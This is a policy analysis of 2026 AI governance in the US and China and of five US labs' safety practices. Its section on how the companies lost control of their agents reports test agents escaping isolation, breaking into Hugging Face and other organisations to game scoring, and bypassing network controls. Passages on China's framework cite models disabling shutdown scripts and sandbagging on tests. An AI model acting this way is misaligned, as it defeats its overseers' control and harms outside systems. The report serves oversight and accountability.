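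The task force has 120 days to report to Trump, so its recommendations are due in February 2027. It will consider subjects including standards for advanced models, cybersecurity and the dangers of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. At its first meeting, in mid-October, it commissioned a study of three kinds of risk. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists these as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Sacks, who was satisfied with the accord, heads the council that will carry out the study.

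The most significant proposal is a legal duty to report incidents. Under its charter, the task force will reportedly consider whether AI developers should have to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round safeguards. Clayton has said that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat". He cited Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes the incident. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress.

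The Justice Department also set up its own task force in November, but according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will pursue foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI. An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the commission has been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that misdescribed its safeguards could face a legal order, which the accord cannot impose.

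### Indifference or discretion

Trump's statements suggest that he cares little about frontier risk. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for slower AI development in September, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists Trump's response among the obstacles. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he called AI "almost completely good" but added that it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". The revocation of Biden's order, the treatment of CAISI and the lack of any binding federal safety rule are consistent with these statements.

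But an indifferent government would have no reason to build a classified test for hacking ability or to cut off foreign users of a leading American product. These acts fit better with a second reading, that the administration takes some frontier risks seriously but treats them as matters of national security. On this reading, it prefers case-by-case decisions, often made in secret, over rules that bind every developer equally. The choice of an intelligence chief to lead the task force also fits.

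The administration has not applied even this approach consistently. It barred foreigners from one American model for security reasons but licensed the sale of hardware that could be used to build others. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now classes both companies as Chinese military companies. Neither chip maker had delivered any of these chips by May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped sending H200s to China.

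On balance, the second reading explains more of what the government did in 2026. Discretion has an advantage over legislation because officials can act within days when a model alarms them. But it leaves developers dependent on officials' goodwill, as Anthropic discovered, and gives outsiders no standard for judging officials' decisions. A policy built around foreign enemies may also pay too little attention to accidents and loss of control. The accord's point about unintended hacking and the task force's study of model control are the first signs of wider concern, but both came only after AI agents had broken into real systems.

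### Congress

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI safety law, though members of both parties have proposed one. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the House in July 2026. It would require developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to assess safety, undergo independent audits and report incidents. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if they found an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would provide a legal basis for the kind of power the Commerce Department improvised against Fable 5, and a stated test for using it.

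Other proposals go further. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up a federal safety agency. Another, from Representative Ted Lieu, would require developers to be able to shut down their systems.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January. In one exit poll, 56% of respondents said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues note that the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. Any bill would also need Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

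### The states

California and New York have laws aimed at the risks of frontier AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer that has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger, and it may not punish employees who report serious dangers. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Companies had promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks, and the law now requires them to do so, but each company still chooses its own thresholds.

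New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Many state laws deal with more familiar harms. For example, since January 2026 Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers, and required them to tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring.

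The White House has tried to block much state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then signed an executive order that December. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge such laws in court, and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits that xAI and the Justice Department had brought against the 2024 act.

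The industry's argument for a single federal law has some merit. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, says conflicting state requirements are especially costly for small businesses. But a federal law that replaces state rules can leave the public less protected, depending on how Congress writes it. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred new state requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

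The disagreement does not simply follow party lines. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. He opposes the FRONTIER Act's original three-year limit on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

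### Talks with China

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's analysts say that the Geneva channel ended when the US administration changed, mainly because diplomats ran it without institutions that had both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. They say both sides still have this weakness.

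Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026, and on 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The US calls the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while China calls them the "AI" dialogue. The passages on the channel do not define an incident, so it is unclear whether either government would have to report, say, an escaped agent that had attacked only domestic companies.

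Before leaving for the next exchange, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. He wanted them to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would extend the 2024 understanding well beyond nuclear weapons, but it does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

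## How the leading US companies differ in their safety practice

Federal law sets no safety standard for frontier models, so each of the five leading American developers largely decides when a model is too dangerous to release. Their safety practices can usefully be compared by what each company's safety framework requires, who inside the company can stop a release and who can overrule them, which outsiders test the models, how much staff time and computing power the company devotes to safety, and what it lobbies for.

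The resources companies devote to safety are the hardest of these to compare. None of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index measures how many people or how much computing power a company assigns to safety. The closest indicators cover safety research and support for outside researchers. A company could also easily inflate its figures by counting commercially useful work as safety work. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

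### Anthropic

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 24 February 2026. Under it, the company publishes Risk Reports, in which it estimates how much danger its models pose and gives its reasons. The August 2026 report has chapters on chemical and biological weapons, on misalignment (a model acting on aims its makers did not intend) and on AI systems that automate AI research. Anthropic writes one version for internal use and removes sensitive passages from the public one. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute liked the detail and the commitment to third-party audits, but wanted Anthropic to replace verbal thresholds with numerical ones and restore its pause commitment.

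CB-1 and CB-2 are examples of verbal thresholds. CB-1 concerns a model's ability to help people produce known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the technical report published with the models, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached CB-2. No test score marks where significant help ends and CB-2 begins, so the decision depends heavily on the company's judgement.

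Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, is its responsible scaling officer, the manager in charge of applying its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2025 versions of the policy, the responsible scaling officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model was safe enough to release. Both have a personal interest in the company's success. Outside evaluators may criticise their decision but cannot stop a release.

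Those evaluators now see more than outsiders usually do. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. They come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Six of them have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

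Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish.
- The middle tier gives them more information and lets them publish without approval. Anthropic may remove certain passages, and the evaluators may publicly challenge the removals.
- The top tier, which METR has, adds employee-like access on similar publishing terms.

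SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August report, so the public will get an outside opinion on Anthropic's biological risk claims only if Anthropic approves it. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is another evaluator at an early stage. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, although Anthropic later became more open in the talks. Experts also see a weakness in companies choosing their own reviewers.

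Anthropic asks for stricter laws than any of its American rivals do. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. Amodei wants qualified third parties to test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He would limit this power to those four risks and add protection against political favouritism, which Anthropic had reason to want after its dispute with the Pentagon. The company also supported the transparency laws in California and New York, and SB 315 in Illinois.

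Sceptics see self-interest in this. In September, David Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said their appeals would otherwise look like "just another bid for regulatory capture" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Large companies can afford compliance costs that might keep smaller rivals out. But the proposal would let officials block Anthropic's own models, and a computing threshold would exempt most small developers.

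Anthropic has less control over what customers do with its models. The Future of Life Institute describes Amodei's response to questions about Claude's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used Claude, but maintained that the use did not break the company's rules because a human had made the final decision. A company that cannot find out how a customer used its model can only weakly enforce limits on that use.

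### OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier to follow, and a Critical model could open up new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it needs them during development as well, because such a model could do damage before release. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

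In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. It limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI made the designation itself, and a company may benefit from advertising how powerful its model is. Still, the designation required OpenAI to withhold a capability that many security firms would have paid for.

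Britain's AI Security Institute tested Astra before release in a simulated network, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs the model attacked targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). This suggests that OpenAI had good reason to be careful about what the model might do unprompted, but it does not confirm the Critical label, which depends on what a model can do.

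OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and advises on whether the safeguards are adequate. The company's leaders can override the group, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers asked OpenAI to remove that power. Every company needs an executive to make the final decision, but OpenAI could at least promise to publish every override.

The same reviewers put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic on risk assessment because it tested for a wider range of dangers and worked with more varied outside testers. METR, for example, evaluated the programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its November 2025 release (METR, *November 2025 progress report*, 2025). OpenAI also regularly reports on malicious uses of its systems that it has disrupted. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators.

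OpenAI's political record is mixed. It has called for global institutions that could slow AI development when necessary, and on 9 September 2026 it asked for mandatory national safety rules. But its president, Greg Brockman, was one of the first large donors to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections). *A deal not worth making*, published in the newsletter Transformer in October 2025, describes the super PAC as part of an effort to obtain industry-friendly AI rules, at a time when the industry was pressing Congress to override state laws. The article expresses doubt that such money swings elections. The same newsletter noted that OpenAI had served subpoenas on more non-profits than people had realised. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to bring its policy positions into line with its stated safety commitments.

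### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds that the company calls Critical Capability Levels. Recent updates have extended the framework to cover models that manipulate people, misalignment, and risks from models that only Google's staff use. The last addition matters because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it to customers. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers welcomed the wider coverage but wanted thresholds that outsiders could measure and an independent audit of whether the company follows its policy.

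According to the Future of Life Institute, it is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of the executive leadership. Its reviewers suggested appointing an executive risk officer. OpenAI's procedure has a known weakness, while outsiders cannot tell whether Google DeepMind has a procedure that would stop a release executives wanted.

Google has let outsiders examine unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI let the non-profit test internal models and read their chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. METR examined whether AI agents could deliberately cause harm inside the company that runs them, considering the agents' capabilities, possible motives and opportunities. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could decide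 which of its unpublished evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the conclusions. These terms are better than the approval that SecureBio needs, though a company could still keep unfavourable evidence private.

Google DeepMind's leaders have publicly backed slower development. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder, wrote on social media in September that Amodei's essay on pacing "points towards the right path forward", but added that the details needed work. Legislators cannot tell from such an endorsement which bill the company would support. Reviewers for the index had already asked the company to bring its stance on legislation into line with such messages.

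### Meta

Meta has expanded its safety framework to describe in more detail how it identifies risks and works out how a model could cause a catastrophe, and has added provisions on loss of control. Its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws, also covers catastrophic risks. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no mechanism for auditing whether Meta follows the framework.

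Meta's first framework, in February 2025, left the final judgement about a model's risk to senior decision-makers, so it is important that junior staff can warn them. Meta's written whistleblowing policy is reasonable, but the reviewers thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company, and by suppressing dissent in other ways. An engineer who has seen this may well keep quiet about a failed safety test.

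METR's tests for the *Frontier Risk Report* are the best evidence that Meta lets outsiders examine its strongest models. Meta has also set up its own super PACs, which Transformer groups with Leading the Future, so it can spend directly on electing legislators who favour lighter rules. Anthropic, by contrast, has promised substantial funding for its proposals on mandatory testing.

### xAI

xAI has a framework, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. In practice, then, a model could exceed the threshold and xAI could release it without breaking its own rules. The reviewers also found large gaps in the company's testing, including no data on whether its models can carry out AI research. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI had not answered the institute's survey, so a team may exist that the reviewers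 did not see, but the other four companies have all shown more.

Nobody outside xAI knows who would stop a dangerous release, or whether Elon Musk would listen to that person. xAI allows some outside testing, including by CAISI, and METR's *Featured Research* lists it among the developers that have provided access to, and free use of, their models. xAI was not one of the four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report*.

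Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, as Berkowitz points out, but in September he shared Amodei's essay with the words "Dario is right". His company, xAI, has meanwhile sued to stop Colorado's 2024 AI law. The two positions are compatible if Musk wants federal or voluntary limits instead of state ones, but xAI has not adopted a binding internal rule, which it could do without anyone's permission.

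### How OpenAI and Anthropic lost control of their agents

Events in 2026 tested supervision at the two companies with the most developed safety procedures. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 of the agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR published these figures in an independent investigation on 26 August and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test would be scored.

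OpenAI's supervisors evidently did not notice the board or the attack in time to stop it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A full technical report followed on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. OpenAI strengthened its internal controls, paused some training and said it would rewrite its safety rules.

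Despite these changes, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past network controls on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI stopped the run and reported the incident within about five days, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company had become quicker to notice and admit a failure, but it still could not reliably confine its most capable agents. Around the same time, it disclosed that agents had probed US government websites during the summer.

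Anthropic's breaches began earlier and took longer to become public. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests, with the earliest breach in April. Staff had set up the tests wrongly, so models practising attacks could reach other people's systems. Mythos 5 produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic stopped its external cyber tests and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth incident.

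The delay, which may have reached three months or more, could mean that Anthropic was slow to discover the breaches, or slow to tell the public after discovering them. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline may not have applied to all of the breaches, because some may not have met the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's openness still deserves some credit. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research published their own findings about the Hugging Face attack, which let outsiders check OpenAI's version. METR has also been looking into the wider series of hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But the incidents make the companies' frameworks weaker evidence of careful practice. Both companies had written at length about models that act against their makers' wishes, yet failed at the more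 ordinary task of checking what a test system was connected to.

### METR's review of Anthropic

A separate METR investigation gives the closest outside view so far of development inside a leading company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The question bears on recursive self-improvement, and faster improvement leaves the company less time to develop safeguards for each model.

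Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power and of the efficiency of its training methods, headcounts, staff surveys and internal analyses. METR also held about 15 interviews. thezvi quotes the list at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic refused a few requests for information it considered too sensitive.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. METR found that this number has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking other evidence into account, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3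 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts AI's share at about 80%, citing a METR estimate that is very uncertain. On that estimate, Anthropic's progress would have sped up by a factor of only about 1.2 without the extra help from AI.

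Anthropic's researchers still direct the work and use the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, they reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may spend the time saved waiting for an experiment to finish.

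The estimate may be too high. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and AI may have improved most on such tasks. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. However, METR found no convincing sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would slow Anthropic in the next 12 months, although its view of these limits changed several times during the work. The acceleration is also hard to see from outside, because much of it appears in models that Anthropic has not released. The system card for Haiku 5.5, a recently released model, gave a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included the newer internal models.

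Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It records Anthropic's explanation that the information could speed up other developers. McCandlish defended the decision on the same ground but said the information was also commercially sensitive, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both motives favor withholding the information, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the secrecy is for safety.

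METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the company's own thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. It also said the public version of the August report understated the acceleration under way. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further and wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report on where the company stood against its policy.

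METR (2026) had raised a related problem in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and objected that the company had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR later reported that AI had sped up research in this way. In the May review, METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

Anthropic's terms for outside review have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's misalignment chapter in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it made no redactions. METR had far more access for the study of acceleration, and Anthropic redacted heavily. Under the October 2026 arrangement, Anthropic gives up its veto over findings about risk but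 may still require narrowly defined redactions.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. Its conclusions embarrassed Anthropic two weeks before the company's stock market listing, which is some evidence that this dependence has not kept METR from criticizing the companies. No outsider has published a comparable study of the other four companies, so METR's findings do not show that Anthropic is accelerating faster than they are.

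### The five companies side by side

| Company | Safety framework | Who can stop a release | Outside testers | Resources for safety | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Detailed Risk Reports; verbal thresholds | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer (2025 policy) | METR, embedded; SecureBio; Faculty; CAISI | Share unknown | Mandatory testing and state power to block release |
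| OpenAI | High and Critical levels | Leaders, who can override the Safety Advisory Group | METR; British institute; CAISI | Share unknown | Asks for national rules; president funded industry super PAC |
| Google DeepMind | Wide coverage; thresholds hard to measure | Unclear | METR; CAISI | Share unknown | Supports pacing; stance on bills criticised |
| Meta | More detail on threats; no audit mechanism | Senior decision-makers (2025 framework) | METR; bug bounties | Share unknown | Own super PACs |
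| xAI | Thresholds do not bind release decisions | Unclear | CAISI; some access for METR | No evidence of a meaningful safety team | Musk supports pacing; xAI sued over Colorado's law |

On several of these points, American companies differ more from one another than they do, on average, from Chinese companies. In the July index, Anthropic and xAI are 2.01 points apart, while the averages for the five American and three Chinese companies are about one point apart. A gap between extremes will usually be larger than a gap between averages, so the individual domains are more informative. On governance, the American grades range from Anthropic's B to xAI's F, and Z.ai and DeepSeek also received an F. On current harms, the American grades range from B- to F, yet the two national averages are almost the same, at roughly 1.5 and 1.4 on the index's scale.

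Risk assessment is the exception. Even xAI earned a D- for testing its models for dangerous capabilities, while all three Chinese developers got an F. Converted to numbers, the American average is about 1.8 points above the Chinese average, and the best and worst American companies are 1.6 points apart. In mid-2026, how well developers had shown outsiders that they test for frontier risk therefore still differed more between the two countries than among the American companies.

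## What the Chinese state requires of AI developers

A Chinese developer may test a chatbot for harmful answers before launch because the state would not otherwise let it open the service, while an American developer runs such tests mostly under its own policy. Much of what Chinese companies do on safety is compliance of this kind. It can protect users as well as voluntary work does, but because it is required, it is weak evidence of how much a company's managers care about safety.

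### Before a chatbot opens

The central rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, leads enforcement. Providers must carry out a security assessment and register with the CAC before launching any service that could sway public opinion, a category that in practice includes every general-purpose chatbot.

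The company first tests its own model or pays a third party to do so. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, publishes the usual guide. Its February 2024 version asks a company to:

1. Sample each source of training data and reject any in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.
2. Write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and get acceptable answers to at least 90%.
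3. Ask questions that the model ought to refuse, and show that it refuses at least 95%.
4. Ask questions that it ought to answer, including some about China's political system and history, and show that it refuses no more than 5%.

The last test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse to discuss China at all. The company then sends its results to the CAC's provincial office, where officials ask the model their own questions before the central regulator decides. A company that builds its service on someone else's registered model goes through a simpler provincial procedure.

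Most of the 31 risks concern a model's output, from violations of "core socialist values" to unreliable medical advice. TC260 also advised providers in 2024 to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of these.

### Labels and artificial companions

Since 1 September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. They must add a visible or audible label showing that the content is AI-generated, and a hidden label in the file's metadata identifying the provider. Social media platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and warn users when they find it. These rules address fraud and false news and apply equally to weak and powerful models.

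Rules on human-like AI services, such as artificial companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the CAC published in December 2025 would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to hand the conversation to a human if a user spoke of suicide. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba were about to disable custom human-like agents because of the rules.

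All these duties fall on whoever offers a service. Chinese legal and industry experts, including employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, explained in the journal *Science* in 2025 that the rules exempt scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the research group Concordia AI, summarises their article. The exemption matters a great deal because Chinese developers usually publish their models' weights. A company must register the chatbot it runs for the Chinese public, but it does not have to pass the same assessment before releasing the underlying model for anyone to download. The experts defended the exemption as good for innovation, but wanted a more cautious approach to frontier models because of the "extreme risks" of misuse.

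Parliament did not close this gap when it revised the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The new article on AI calls for better ethics guidelines and risk monitoring but, according to the same newsletter, puts no new obligations on developers.

### Frontier risk in the national framework

Chinese officials have written about frontier risk in increasing detail, mostly in non-binding documents. The most important is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 prepares under the CAC's guidance and has revised every year since 2024. Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

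The first version of TC260's framework described loss of control as a future possibility, in which an AI system might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for power. The second added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. The third, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), describes real cases in which models disabled a shutdown script to keep working, or deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. It also describes models that broke out of a test environment and attacked real external systems to raise their scores, which closely resembles what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July. The preface calls for vigilance about recursive self-improvement, because the technology might move faster than people can foresee or control.

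The committee treats both open and closed release as risky. Open weights carry familiar dangers, but outsiders cannot easily audit a closed model's safeguards. TC260 had raised the misuse of open models in version 2.0 a year earlier. Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered that acknowledgement significant but found the remedy unsatisfying, because it was only a call for stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others.

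Framework 3.0 has no legal force of its own. In a television interview republished by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies. He also expects companies that follow it to win more trust from customers. The framework may matter more in China than a similar text would in the United States, because the regulator that would use it also decides whether a chatbot may launch.

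TC260's framework grades risk by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five grades in version 2.0, from low to extremely serious. But reaching a given level of capability triggers no mandatory duty. A developer could release a model capable of designing a new pathogen without breaking any rule in the framework, although officials might well intervene under other powers.

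TC260 understands *anquan* broadly. The dangers it lists to AI supply chains include "certain countries" using export controls to cut off chips and software. This is a complaint about American policy and has nothing to do with how a model behaves.

### The bodies that write standards and run tests

TC260 set up a separate working group on AI safety, WG9, in March 2026. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs it, and its vice-chairs come from bodies including the national cyber emergency team and a police ministry research institute. At the first meeting, Zhou asked the group to anticipate frontier risks, but the priorities for 2026 listed by AI Safety in China are closer to everyday use, including agents, human-like services, personal data and the grading of applications. The group discussed 16 proposed national standards at its second meeting in May, according to Trivium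 China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

Most Chinese national standards are voluntary, but regulators can give them force by using them in registration. China has also begun drafting a mandatory standard on the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse, who founded and runs Concordia AI, says it would be the first of its kind in the world, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The standard would build on a policy issued in May, in which the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a danger of agents and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper actions. This is the closest China comes to a state duty on loss of control, though it concerns agents in use and does not set a capability at which a developer must stop.

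The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, runs one of the country's best-known testing programmes. In February 2026 it widened its AI Safety Benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. The benchmark results do not affect whether a company may release a model, and CAICT has usually published them without naming the models. It has not promised to run all the new tests soon, and the categories it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the benchmark. Its first results of the year were for agents that run on users' own devices. Many of those agents did not reliably refuse malicious tasks.

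A second benchmark suggests that the older priorities remain strong. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a research centre led by the industry ministry began recruiting companies in July to help build it. The benchmark's six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It is to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's 2024 guide for chatbots.

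The China AI Safety and Development Association began in February 2025 as a network of universities, state research centres and think tanks, including CAICT. Foreigners often see it as the Chinese equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute, and its leaders have described it in similar terms. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, June 2025) found that it mainly represented China abroad and advised the government. Several members tested models, but the association itself did not, and it could not impose requirements on developers. Singer, Elmgren and Guest thought that many of the experts involved were sincerely worried about catastrophe, but that the government supported the association more to gain a place in international talks than out of such worry.

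### "Powerful but governable"

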